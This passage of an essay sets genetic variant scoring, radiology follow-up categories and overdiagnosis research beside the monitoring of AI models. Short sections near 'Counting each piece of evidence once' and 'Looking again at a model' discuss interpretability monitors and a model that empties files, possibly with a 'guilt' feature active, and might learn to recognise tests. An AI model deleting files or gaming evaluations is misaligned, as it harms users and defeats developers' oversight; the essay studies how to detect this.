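Moderate evidence then multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 4.3, strong evidence by 18.7 and very strong evidence by 350. Evidence that a variant is benign divides the odds by the same factors. A follow-up paper, *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), converted these factors into points that laboratories now add up, with −1 for supporting benign evidence and −4 for strong benign evidence.

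A hypothetical variant that changes one building block of a protein starts with 0 points and a 10% probability of being pathogenic. A well-established laboratory test shows that the altered protein doesn't work, which adds 4 points and raises the probability to 68%. The variant is missing from population databases, which adds 1 point and raises it to 81%. A computer program predicts damage, which adds another point, and with 6 points the variant is classed as likely pathogenic, at 90%. Under the 2015 weights, absence from the databases would have added 2 points, and the variant would have reached 6 points without the computer prediction. If affected relatives later turn out not to carry the variant, it loses 4 points and the probability drops to 32%.

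| Points | Probability from a 10% start | Probability from a 1% start | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | Uncertain |
| 1 | 19% | 2% | Uncertain |
| 2 | 32% | 4% | Uncertain |
| 3 | 50% | 8% | Uncertain |
| 4 | 68% | 16% | Uncertain |
| 5 | 81% | 28% | Uncertain |
| 6 | 90% | 45% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 99.4% | 94% | Pathogenic |

Points also handle conflicting evidence better. Suppose a variant knocks out a gene, and there are two moderate pieces of evidence that it causes disease and one supporting piece that it is benign. Under a literal reading of the 2015 rules, it is a VUS because the evidence conflicts, but its 11 points correspond to a 99.7% probability that it causes disease.

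Tavtigian and colleagues found that 16 of the 18 combinations they tested fitted the scheme. The misfit that worried them more was the rule that two strong pieces of evidence make a variant pathogenic, because two strong pieces come to only 8 points, or 97.5%, which falls short of 99%. The 2015 group did not have this mathematics in mind, so the fit is good evidence that its members' judgements were consistent with one another, but not that they were right. The factor of 2.08 comes from the 10% start and the 90% boundary, not from counting how often variants with a given kind of evidence prove harmful. With the points, researchers can check the judgements by testing each kind of evidence on variants whose class is already known and seeing whether it deserves its weight.

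### Where the 10% comes from

Tavtigian and colleagues give three reasons for starting at 10%. A test of a panel of relevant genes might turn up about ten variants, perhaps one of which causes the illness. Researchers had measured a rate of roughly 10% for several common types of variant in BRCA1 and BRCA2. The 2015 rules also put a variant with no evidence in the uncertain class, which only makes sense if it starts at 10% or higher. With these point values, the classes remain consistent for starting probabilities from 10% to 32%.

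The same invented variant might instead turn up in a healthy person with no family history, tested for some other reason. A starting probability of 1% may be more realistic here. The odds then begin at 1 to 99, and the same 6 points raise them to about 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%. A laboratory that used only the points would still classify the variant as "likely pathogenic", although it is more likely to be harmless. The variant would need 10 points to exceed 90%. A variant with no evidence would stay at 1%, far inside the likely benign range, but under the rules it would be classified as uncertain.

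The geneticists who built the system know about this problem. Richards and colleagues urged extra caution with variants unrelated to the reason for testing, and Garrett and colleagues say that such variants need a higher total. The 2020 paper on the points system lists the narrow range of starting probabilities among its weaknesses. Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024*, the UK rules, point out that the laboratory usually doesn't know the starting probability unless the doctor has asked about a single gene or a small group of genes. Even the general figure may be too high. *acmgscaler*, which describes a software tool for weighing variant evidence, cites a newer estimate of 4.4%. If each point kept its value, 6 points would then give a probability of about 79%, and the variant would still be a VUS.

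The same problem would presumably arise with AI models, because a monitor that scans every training transcript is like a laboratory that tests healthy people. A developer could use the same classes and arithmetic, but would have to adjust the cut-offs depending on where the finding turned up.

### Where "benign" begins

Sources differ on how many negative points make a variant benign. Richards and colleagues set no probability for this class, and Tavtigian and colleagues used a limit of 0.1%. If a variant starts with a 10% probability of being pathogenic, −6 points lower that to 0.14% and −7 points lower it to 0.07%, so a strict 0.1% limit requires −7. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study that applied the 2020 points system, uses −7. UK laboratories use −6 because they round 0.14% down to 0.1%.

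The draft of the next standard moves the benign cut-off much further. Laner reports that it sets the cut-off at −4 points and allows a benign variant a 1% chance of being pathogenic, which mirrors the 99% for a pathogenic variant. If a variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic, −4 points lower that chance to about 0.6%. A variant with −4 or −5 points is likely benign under the published cut-offs and would become benign under the draft without any new evidence.

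The UK rules also require at least two pieces of evidence before a laboratory can move a variant out of the uncertain class, whatever its score, unless the variant is too common. A variant with one very strong piece of evidence has 8 points and a calculated probability of 97.5%, but it remains a VUS until other evidence corroborates it. The rule protects patients against a single mistaken result, but it also means that the probability for a "VUS" in a British report isn't always between 10% and 90%.

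### What a single uncertain class hides

A variant with 5 points has an 81% chance of being pathogenic, and one more supporting result would make it likely pathogenic. A variant with 0 points has a 10% chance, and one supporting piece of evidence that it is benign would take it below the uncertain range. Both are reported as being of "uncertain significance", so a doctor who reads only that label can't tell which one the patient has.

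Richards and colleagues allowed laboratories to subdivide the VUS class, particularly for internal use. British laboratories use a temperature scale that runs from an "ice-cold" VUS with 1 point to a "hot" one with 5. Garrett and colleagues write that the scale shows how much evidence is missing, so that colleagues can speak of a four-point VUS that needs two more points for an upgrade, and that it could help a laboratory decide which variants to keep monitoring. They also recommend that a team of specialists discuss five-point variants in well-studied cancer genes for possible inclusion in the patient's report, because research on those genes moves fast and an upgrade is quite possible.

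The draft standard reduces this to three subclasses. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, describes a test version in which VUS-low covers 0 to 1 point, VUS-mid 2 to 3, and VUS-high 4 to 5. If a variant starts with a 10% probability of being pathogenic, these ranges correspond to probabilities of 10% to 19%, 32% to 50%, and 68% to 81%. Mighton and colleagues hope that the subclasses will let clinicians concentrate on the variants most worth following up, and note that laboratories with long experience of subclasses reclassify each at a different rate. The follow-up can be as simple as testing the parents. If a patient has a VUS-high with 5 points and the laboratory confirms that the variant is new in the patient, this strong evidence adds 4 points, which brings the total to 9 and the probability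 to 98.8%.

The subclasses also have limits. A score of 0 can mean that there is no evidence about a variant, or that two strong pieces of evidence have cancelled out. Biesecker and colleagues' test set includes a variant with conflicting data that scores 0 and is classed as VUS-low. Someone investigating that variant would want to find out which result is wrong, whereas someone investigating a variant with no evidence would need to find some. The score doesn't distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to follow the UK advice and list each piece of evidence in an appendix to the report. The percentages also depend on the starting probability of 10%. If it is 1% instead, a VUS-high variant has only a 16% to 28% probability of being pathogenic.

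### Counting each piece of evidence once

Adding points multiplies the odds, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a laboratory runs five prediction programs on one variant, all five predict damage, and the laboratory gives each a point. The probability that the variant causes disease would rise from 10% to 81%. But the programs draw on much the same data about evolution and protein structure, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Richards and colleagues count all the programs together as one piece of evidence, and only if they agree, which would raise the probability to just 19%.

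Many laboratories have since tightened this further by using a single program, such as REVEL, which combines 18 others into one score. Farris advises choosing the program in advance, because a laboratory that looks at several first may pick the one that gives the answer it hoped for.

Overlap between different kinds of evidence is harder to spot. Garrett and colleagues went through the debatable pairs one by one:

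- A laboratory may not add a computer prediction to the very strong evidence for a variant that knocks out a gene, because the programs often take that effect into account already.
- It may combine a prediction with a laboratory test of how the protein works. If the test concerns splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins the gene's message, it may not, because the laboratory has already used the prediction in judging the test.
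- It may count a variant as both frequent in patients and absent from healthy people, but only if it takes the population figures from a different source each time.
- It may not count a previously known pathogenic variant twice, once for causing the same change in the protein and once for affecting the same position.

When two kinds of evidence only partly overlap, a cap on their combined points can replace a ban on using them together. For example, a variant may lie in a stretch of a gene where harmful changes cluster, and a program may also predict that it is damaging. Farris gives this pair a joint limit of 4 points, however strong each piece looks. Durkie and colleagues describe a grid that now covers every possible combination of criteria.

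The same patient can also be counted twice. Research groups sometimes publish overlapping sets of cases, or one family attends two clinics, so a variant seen in three people can seem to have been seen in five. Richards and colleagues recommend looking for shared authors or institutions as a first clue that cases overlap.

The 2015 guidelines left one gap by giving supporting weight to a classification from a reputable source, even if the laboratory couldn't see the evidence behind it. The laboratory could therefore count the same evidence twice without knowing. Laboratories have since largely dropped the criterion, and Laner tells his audience never to adopt anyone's classification uncritically, including his own.

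Not everyone follows the rules. Laner shows a series of faulty classifications, including a variant that someone had called likely pathogenic on evidence worth 2 points. He suspects a bias towards finding something. He advises assuming that a variant is not pathogenic and trying to refute that, rather than assuming that it is pathogenic and trying to prove it.

The rules against double counting may be the part of the system that would carry over to AI most directly. A rule modelled on genetics would cap how much a feature and an activation verbalizer can contribute together when both read the same activations. It would also treat a grading model's verdict as a summary of evidence already counted.

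### The revised standard

ACMG and AMP have been working on a successor to the 2015 guidelines, called SVC v4.0, with the College of American Pathologists and the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US consortium that refines the rules for individual criteria. Farris expected in course materials that the points system would become official by 2026, but Mighton and colleagues still called the standard "upcoming" that spring. In October 2026, the notice on ClinGen's online calculator for trying out the new rules still described them as a draft and not for clinical use. The standard appears to be unpublished, so the details below may change.

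The draft keeps the five classes, but replaces the lists of combinations with the points system and gives the three VUS subclasses standard names and boundaries. According to Laner's summary, it also aims to give clearer guidance on combining evidence for and against a variant. Before scoring anything, laboratories will have to consider how strong the evidence is that the gene causes the disease. Flow diagrams will replace some of the 2015 caveats. For example, the 2015 guidelines advise caution when a variant cuts a protein short near the end of the gene, but don't specify how many points to take off.

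The draft also uses the scoring to protect against double counting. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft format for storing classifications, groups evidence into three branches: observations in people, the variant's location in the gene, and laboratory tests and predictions. The points in each branch count only up to a fixed maximum. In ClinGen's example, a variant linked to hearing loss earns 5.5 points from observations in affected people, which the cap reduces to 5. The cap doesn't change the variant's class, because its total is 16.

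Some of the new weights depart further from the 2015 guidelines. In Biesecker and colleagues' test set, one variant becomes likely benign on a single negative point. The UK rules would not allow this, and several of the geneticists who tried out the draft disagreed with classifications of this kind. Another variant reaches 8 points and becomes likely pathogenic on predictive data alone. Richards and colleagues ruled that out in 2015, when prediction programs were right 65% to 80% of the time. The programs have improved since, but no evidence from patients, relatives or laboratory experiments supports such a classification, so the 8 points are only as reliable as researchers' tests of the programs.

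## The case for tying each class to an action: how radiology grades what it sees

A geneticist who classes a variant as uncertain gives a probability, and the patient's doctor has to decide what to do. Radiologists also grade findings by probability, but most of their classes come with an instruction for the next step, so doctor and patient can act before anyone knows what the finding is.

### Breast imaging, category by category

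The American College of Radiology (ACR) first published its Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, in 1993. The current edition dates from late 2025. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives these categories for mammograms:

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not stated | More images, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
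| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another mammogram in 6 months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
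| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proven | Not stated | Care by a surgeon or oncologist, usually with surgery |

Categories 1 and 2 differ only in whether the radiologist has something harmless to describe, such as a cyst. The most important boundary is a 2% chance of cancer, because above it the advice changes from waiting to biopsy. A lesion with a 3% chance of being cancer and one with a 97% chance both lead to a biopsy, so the subdivisions of category 4 don't affect the next step. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), who review the new edition in *BI-RADS v2025*, expect the subdivisions to help doctors communicate the risk and check their own performance.

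A genetic variant with a 10% to 90% probability of being pathogenic stays in the uncertain class, while a breast lesion with the same probability of being cancer is biopsied. This is probably because a biopsy can usually show within days whether the lesion is cancer, and geneticists seldom have a comparable test.

Radiologists use category 0 when they can't give a final grade yet. The new edition divides it into cases that need more images and cases that need the patient's earlier mammograms, a change that ACR (2025) attributes to amended US federal rules. Minichetti and colleagues stress that a finding that already looks suspicious should go straight into category 4 or 5, not category 0. Genetics has no equivalent of category 0, so a variant that nobody has studied shares the uncertain class with one that remains doubtful after years of work.

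In category 3, waiting is acceptable only if both the probability of cancer and the harm from a short delay are low. RSNA's *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020) requires the finding to be one of a few types with a known cancer risk below 2%, and any cancer to be unlikely to spread before the next scan. *Assessment and Management of Challenging BI-RADS Category 3 Mammographic Lesions* (2018) specifies that the radiologist must also finish the diagnostic work-up before recommending short-interval follow-up.

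According to *How to improve your breast cancer program*, the woman then has a scan every six months for two to three years. If the finding hasn't changed by then, it moves to category 2.

### The evidence for waiting

Radiologists came to accept this policy after following women who waited instead of having an immediate biopsy. In a 1991 study, Sickles tracked 3,184 consecutive probably benign lesions that nobody could feel, with four mammograms over three years or slightly longer. Seventeen (0.5%) turned out to be cancer. In 15 of these, a change on a mammogram revealed the cancer before a lump could be felt. All 17 were at stage 0 or 1, the earliest stages, and none of the women had a recurrence over a median of five years. Biopsying every lesion immediately would have meant about 187 biopsies for each cancer found.

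*Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3 after Screening* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2020) examined the policy on a much larger scale, using records from 471 facilities. Of 45,202 women with a category 3 finding, 1,574 had a biopsy straight away. Within two years, doctors diagnosed cancer in 810 of the other 43,628, or 1.86%, just under the 2% limit. About 11% of the women who waited eventually had a biopsy, and one in six of those biopsies found cancer.

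About a third of the 810 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue. Among the invasive cancers found within six months, 12% of those with lymph node results had spread to the nodes. This is less reassuring than Sickles's result, but it doesn't show that waiting was to blame, because some cancers may have spread before the first scan. RSNA describes a case closer to what doctors typically hope for from the policy. A 59-year-old woman had a few specks of calcium in her breast. Seven months later she had more, and a biopsy found invasive cancer in patches 1 to 2 mm across. The four lymph nodes her doctors checked were clear.

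The registry's cancer rate is about three and a half times the rate Sickles found, and part of the gap may come from how the registry study selected women. It included only women who had a biopsy or two years of follow-up scans. It therefore counted women with cancer once they had a biopsy but left out healthy women who stopped coming for scans. Not counting women whose scans were too recent, the study excluded about 44,000 for insufficient follow-up, roughly as many as it kept. If none of those 44,000 had cancer, the overall rate would be about 0.9%. Some probably did, so the true rate may lie between 0.9% and the registry's figure. Sickles avoided this problem by finding out what happened in every case, even when a woman skipped scans.

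Some radiologists had argued that the first repeat scan could wait a year. Berg and colleagues reject this because doctors found 58% of the cancers by the six-month visit. But the timing of a diagnosis depends partly on when doctors look, and a first repeat scan at 12 months would have found many of the same cancers. Justifying a six-month scan requires evidence that the extra delay would have let them spread.

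The policy also depends on how likely cancer was before the scan. The registry study left out women who had already had breast cancer. In preliminary results for that group, Wendie Berg found that the cancer rate in category 3 could be as high as 15%. Findings that look the same on a scan may therefore justify waiting in one woman and a biopsy in another.

### Two sets of rules for lung nodules

For lung nodules, the reason for the scan determines which rules apply. Radiologists who screen people at high risk of lung cancer, mainly long-term smokers, use another ACR scheme called Lung-RADS. For nodules found incidentally, they use the rules of the Fleischner Society, a group of chest imaging specialists. *Guidelines for Management of Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Detected on CT Images* (MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues, 2017) is the latest revision of those rules. They apply only to patients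 aged 35 or over who don't have cancer or a weakened immune system. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for family doctors, still relies on both sets of rules.

The table shows how they handle a single solid nodule on a first scan. The Lung-RADS column follows ACR's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022).

| Mean diameter | Lung-RADS, in screening | Fleischner rules, for incidental nodules |
|---|---|---|
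| Under 6 mm | Category 2: next yearly scan | No routine follow-up; optional CT at 12 months if the patient is at high risk |
| 6 to 8 mm | Category 3: CT in 6 months | CT at 6 to 12 months, then at 18 to 24 months (the later scan is optional at low risk) |
| 8 to 15 mm | Category 4A: CT in 3 months, possibly with PET | Consider CT at 3 months, PET or a biopsy |
| 15 mm or more | Category 4B: further tests, which may include a biopsy | Consider CT at 3 months, PET or a biopsy |

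Masci and colleagues explain that the Fleischner rules are meant to avoid follow-up when the chance of cancer is below 1%. For this reason, the 2017 revision raised the minimum nodule size for follow-up from 4 to 6 mm. The rules take the patient's risk into account and often give a range of months for follow-up, which leaves the doctor some discretion. Lung-RADS grades only the nodule, presumably because everyone in a screening programme is already at high risk.

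Lung-RADS has gone further than BI-RADS in defining a class by its action. *Lung-RADS Assessment Categories v1.1* (2019) had a column for the risk of cancer, but the 2022 table has none. It gives only the share of people expected in each category, such as 9% in category 3. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* puts the risk of cancer at less than 1% in categories 1 and 2, 1% to 2% in category 3, 5% to 15% in 4A, and more than 15% in 4B. No category covers risks between 2% and 5%. Radiologists don't need one, because they assign categories by size and growth, but the gap would complicate checking the percentages against outcomes.

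### Growth as the deciding evidence

Size determines the first step, but change matters more afterwards. Masci and colleagues call change the most important factor in judging whether a nodule is malignant. Lung-RADS defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm in mean diameter within 12 months, which allows for measurement error. A 7 mm solid nodule is in category 3 if it is found on a first scan, but in category 4A if it has appeared or grown to that size since the previous scan. Most nodules that stay the same move down a category, from 4A to 3 after three months and from 3 to 2 after six.

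The intervals depend on how fast cancers grow. A malignant solid nodule typically takes between 20 and 400 days to double in volume. Faster growth suggests inflammation and slower growth suggests a benign nodule. Doubling the volume adds only about 26% to the diameter, so growth is easy to miss on a scan.

A 6 mm solid nodule that doubles in volume every 400 days is growing at the slow end of the malignant range. After six months it measures about 6.7 mm, which Lung-RADS classifies as stable, so it moves down to category 2. At the next yearly scan it measures about 8.2 mm. It has grown slightly more than 1.5 mm in 12 months, so it moves directly to category 4B. The six-month scan detects fast-growing cancers, but one that grows this slowly isn't detected until the yearly scan.

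Ground-glass nodules, which look like a haze on the scan, grow even more slowly. The malignant ones take an average of 669 days to double in volume, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules*. A solid nodule that hasn't changed in 18 to 24 months is probably benign, but the Fleischner rules call for five years of follow-up for a single ground-glass nodule of 6 mm or more because it grows so slowly. A follow-up period that suits one kind of finding may be too short to reveal change in another.

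### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, applied the Lung-RADS criteria to scans from a large US trial that had used its own, more cautious definition of a positive result. The false-positive rate fell from 26.6% to 12.8% on first scans and from 21.8% to 5.3% on later scans.

The criteria also missed more cancers, with the share missed rising from 6.5% to 15.1% on first scans and from 6.2% to 21.4% on later ones. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* attributes the drop in false positives to raising the size threshold from 4 mm to 6 mm, and calls the increase in missed cancers slight. That seems too generous, since the share more than doubled on first scans and more than tripled on later ones.

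Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people have lung cancer at their first scan. With Lung-RADS, about 137 fewer people per 1,000 would get a false alarm than under the trial's rules, and doctors would miss roughly one more cancer. This could be worthwhile, since false alarms can lead to harmful procedures and the next yearly scan may catch the missed cancer in time. Pinsky and colleagues could not test that, because they graded the scans years later, after the patients' doctors had followed the trial's rules.

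### When the follow-up doesn't happen

Recommending a repeat scan does little for patients who don't return. In the breast registry, only 72.5% of the women due for a six-month mammogram had one. The true share was probably lower, because the study excluded women who disappeared from the records. In *Mammographic follow-up of low-suspicion lesions* (1991), an early study of 144 mammograms with recommended repeat scans, attendance fell from 88% at four months to 47% at three years.

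Patients seem more likely to miss a follow-up when it is some months away. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 7.2% of women had no further tests when the radiologist recommended immediate tests, compared with 36.8% when the advice was to come back after a short interval. Some of the women told to come back later may have been less worried. In another study in the review, women were more likely to have timely follow-up if the radiologist's report made a specific recommendation.

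Follow-up of lung nodules is no better. *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway* cites a study of emergency patients in which doctors followed up fewer than a third of incidental nodules as the Fleischner rules advised. In *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a nationwide study, more than 30% of patients had no follow-up CT within a year. But among those who were alive and free of cancer at that point, the later risk of lung cancer was below 1%, so doctors may have been right to skip many of those scans.

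Hospitals can improve follow-up attendance with electronic tracking and standard wording in reports. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up of Pulmonary Nodules* reviewed such measures and found favourable results in every study. Such uniform results call for some caution, since researchers may not have published failed attempts.

### Is "probably benign" a way to avoid deciding?

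A radiologist reluctant to call a finding benign or suspicious can put it in category 3, and the patient may then have years of extra scans because of that indecision. *BI-RADS 3*, a review of the category, describes it as perhaps the hardest to use properly. Radiologists often disagree about what belongs there, and it means different things in mammography, ultrasound and MRI. The original definition covered lesions with no earlier images for comparison, but *Assessment and Management of Challenging BI-RADS Category 3 Mammographic Lesions* reports that radiologists now also apply it to many lesions that do have earlier images.

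*How to improve your breast cancer program* responds that this is a misuse of the category, which radiologists should reserve for findings that are almost certainly benign and never use for indeterminate ones. The 2% limit supports this response. A radiologist who really can't tell whether a lesion is cancer must think the probability is well above 2%, which puts the lesion in category 4. The objection applies more strongly to the uncertain class in genetics, because that class has no such limit and takes every variant that fits nowhere else.

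The registry results also offer some support. If radiologists had often put suspicious lesions in category 3, the cancer rate would probably have exceeded 2%. Women whose findings doctors later moved down to category 1 or 2 had a cancer rate of only 0.54% over the next 12 months, so the category did identify a group at higher risk. But an average over 471 facilities can hide misuse of category 3 by individual radiologists. It is also a poor way to detect harmless findings put in category 3 that belonged in category 2, because these lower the cancer rate. The 2025 edition of BI-RADS adds the outcomes of initial category 3 assessments to its standard audit, which should let each practice check its own use of the category.

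### Looking again at a model

Developers could handle an unexplained internal finding in a similar way, although this is an inference from radiology. They would write down a test when the finding first appears, then rerun it unchanged on later snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and on the released version. Testing the released version is especially important because most of the episodes in Anthropic's system cards come from early versions of its models.

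For the emptied files, the developer would recreate the task without the deletion tool. It would run the task many times at each snapshot and record how often the model empties the files and how active the "guilt" feature is when it does. It would also need an equivalent of the 1.5 mm margin. If the model empties the files in 5% of 200 runs at one snapshot and 7% of 200 at the next, the difference could easily be chance. The same difference with 2,000 runs at each snapshot would be unlikely to be chance.

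The interval between tests would have to be an amount of training, because a saved model doesn't change with time. A new stage of training would be another reason to repeat the test. This can be easier than following a patient, because a developer that has kept earlier snapshots can test them to find out when the signal first appeared, while a radiologist may have no earlier scan to consult. However, the developer could still neglect to run the test.

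But these measurements are less dependable than those from a CT scan. A millimetre is the same on every scan, whereas Anthropic found that the effects of features often changed during post-training. A higher "guilt" reading in a later snapshot might mean only that the feature now responds to something else. The developer would need to check the feature against known examples each time, and give more weight to the model's behaviour than to the reading. Even a drop in misconduct could mislead if the later model has learned to recognise the test or has seen it in training.

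A stable result would also be hard to interpret. Radiologists can call a solid nodule benign after two years without change because they know roughly how fast lung cancers grow. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a harmful tendency develops during training, and one that was fully formed at the first test might look the same at every later test. An increase would be a good reason to investigate, but a stable result alone could not justify reclassifying the finding as "benign".

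Category 3 also requires that little harm is likely before the follow-up exam. A developer may be able to meet this condition during training by restricting what the model can access. Meeting it would be much harder after release, when many people use the model and a harmful tendency could do damage before the next scheduled test.

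## The case for looking less and reporting less: overdiagnosis and incidental findings

H. Gilbert Welch, an American doctor and perhaps the best-known critic of overdiagnosis, argues that tests on healthy people turn up many abnormalities that would never have caused trouble, and that doctors do harm by treating them. On this view, a test can leave a patient worse off even when its result is correct. Welch therefore disputes the assumption behind rules for following up a finding, which is that it was worth finding.

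Screening tends to find the less dangerous cancers. A fast-growing cancer may cause symptoms within months of becoming visible on a scan, so it is often discovered between yearly scans. A slow-growing one may stay visible for decades, so almost any scan will catch it. Survival figures can therefore make screening look better than it is. In an invented example, 100 people a year learn they have a certain cancer because they feel ill, and 50 of them die within five years. Screening then diagnoses another 900 people whose cancers would never have hurt them. The same 50 people die, but five-year survival rises from 50% to 95%.

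### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national screening programme for several cancers in 1999. It didn't cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as a cheap extra. In *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, but deaths from the disease stayed at 300 to 400 a year.

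A real epidemic should have raised the number of deaths, and early treatment of dangerous cancers should have lowered it. For deaths to stay steady, the two effects would have had to cancel out for nearly two decades. That is possible, but overdiagnosis is the simpler explanation, especially since pathologists often find small thyroid cancers in people who died of something else.

Nearly everyone with the diagnosis had surgery. About two-thirds had the whole gland removed and need hormone tablets for life. Among more than 15,000 patients whose insurance records the researchers cite, 11% developed a disorder of the nearby glands that control calcium, and 2% had paralysis of the vocal cords.

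In March 2014, a group of eight doctors publicly advised against scanning healthy people for thyroid cancer. Ahn and Welch reported the next year that thyroid operations had fallen by about 35%, so much of the surgery had depended on screening. Thyroid cancer usually grows slowly, so the drop was too recent to show whether anyone died for lack of a scan. The slow growth also makes thyroid cancer an extreme case, and other cancers may have far less overdiagnosis.

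### Monitoring or surgery for early breast lesions

Researchers have studied the same question in a randomised trial of women with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which has not spread beyond the milk ducts. HealthDay's *Watch and wait approach safe for women with precancerous breast condition* (2026) cites research suggesting that four in five cases never become invasive or life-threatening. Doctors can't reliably tell which cases will, so most women have surgery.

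*Active monitoring with or without endocrine therapy* reports the results of COMET, a trial that enrolled 995 women aged 40 or over at 100 US sites between 2017 and 2023. All had hormone-sensitive DCIS of grade 1 or 2, whose cells look less abnormal than those of grade 3. The researchers randomly assigned them to surgery, with or without radiotherapy, or to monitoring, with a physical examination and breast imaging every six months. After two years, 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had been diagnosed with invasive cancer in the same breast. The trial was designed to rule out an excess of 5 percentage points under monitoring, and its results ruled out an excess of even 1 point after allowing for the margin of error.

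Surgery probably didn't cause the extra cancers. Pathologists examine the tissue removed in surgery and sometimes find an invasive cancer that the needle biopsy missed. In a monitored woman, the same cancer is counted only after a scan or an examination reveals it. The patient-advocacy page *Latest DCIS Research*, from DCIS 411, quotes a 2026 editorial suggesting that DCIS cells may not be the source of invasive cancer, since removing them did not reduce it. The trial gives little support to that idea if some of the cancers were already present when it began.

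Many women also didn't follow their assignment. Only 264 of the 473 women in the surgery group had an operation, and 82 of the 484 in the monitoring group had one too. This made the groups more alike, which made it easier for monitoring to look as safe as surgery.

A Dutch trial called LORD gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to HealthDay's *Active surveillance seems safe for grade 1 to 2 DCIS* (2026), it has followed 1,423 women for a median of 23 months. The researchers randomised only the first 73 and let the rest choose, and about three-quarters chose monitoring. Invasive cancer appeared in 9% of the surgery group and 6% of the monitored group, though the monitored group's tumours were slightly larger when found. In EORTC's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS*, Isabel Rubio, a surgeon outside the trial, calls the numbers comparable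 "so far".

Two years is short for a disease this slow. The main result of LORD is due at ten years, and in mid-2026 DCIS 411 still listed the two-year figures as COMET's latest. Longer records exist only for women who went without early surgery outside a trial, and they disagree:

- Ryser, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer outcomes in women without upfront surgery for ductal carcinoma in situ*, followed 1,780 American women. Among those who would have qualified as low-risk for the monitoring trials, 8.5% had invasive cancer in the same breast within eight years.
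- *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites an analysis of US registry data that puts the ten-year risk for a more narrowly defined low-risk group at about 3%.
- *Unresected screen-detected ductal carcinoma in situ*, a study of 311 English women, found a ten-year risk of 9% for low-grade DCIS but 39% for intermediate-grade.

The English figure for intermediate grade is a concern for the trials, because both admitted women with grade 2, which is intermediate. But the figure is based on few women, with a margin of error from 24% to 58%, and Ryser and colleagues' low-risk group also included grade 2. The difference may therefore come from chance or from other features of the patients. The English study also found that the risk rose steadily for at least ten years, so a good result at two years can't settle the question.

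These disagreements affect estimates of overdiagnosis. Surgery for every lesion is hard to defend if 3% of untreated lesions become invasive within ten years, but easy to defend if 39% do. The case for restraint is also weaker for lesions that doctors find outside screening. Mannu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invasive breast cancer and breast cancer death after non-screen detected ductal carcinoma*, counted 3,651 later invasive cancers among 27,543 women in England with such lesions, more than four times the expected number.

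### What doctors do with an uncertain variant

Genetic testing can also lead to needless treatment, and even the laboratory that reports a VUS is uncertain what it means. *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* notes that the 2015 guidelines explicitly tell doctors not to use a VUS in clinical decisions. Doctors should rely instead on the patient's condition and family history. The Genomics Education Programme's *Results*, a British guide, gives the example of a 57-year-old man with advanced prostate cancer and a VUS in BRCA2. The guide says that a VUS is not a basis for action, even though the man's relatives have had breast and ovarian cancer and the variant may look like the explanation.

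Doctors often act on a VUS anyway. *How Variants of Uncertain Significance Impact Clinical Decisions* (Ayappa et al., 2026) reviewed 45 articles. Omnicuris, an education site for doctors, reports that a VUS influenced care in 67% of the studies. Some doctors treated it as benign, some as a weak positive and some as fully pathogenic. A study could count towards the 67% even if few of its patients had different care. The figure is good evidence that doctors often don't follow the rule, but it doesn't show how many patients are harmed as a result.

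The evidence on surgery is more reassuring. In pooled data from cancer-gene research published up to 2020, surgery rates did not differ significantly between patients with a VUS and patients with a benign result. The odds of a preventive mastectomy were about three times as high with a pathogenic variant as with a VUS. *Occurrence of variants of unknown clinical significance in genetic testing* reports that doctors frequently misread a VUS, but that with genetic counselling it doesn't lead to excess surgery. Some women may still have had an operation because of a misread report, even if average rates are similar. Omnicuris notes that doctors outside cancer care were more likely to act on a VUS, so results from cancer clinics may not hold elsewhere.

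Some doctors have responded by telling patients less, so what a patient hears depends on which doctor reads the report. In interviews for *Views of Israeli healthcare professionals regarding communication of genetic variants*, one oncologist said he wouldn't discuss a VUS in detail if he thought it meaningless. If it might matter to relatives, he would refer the patient and "let the genetic counselors worry about it".

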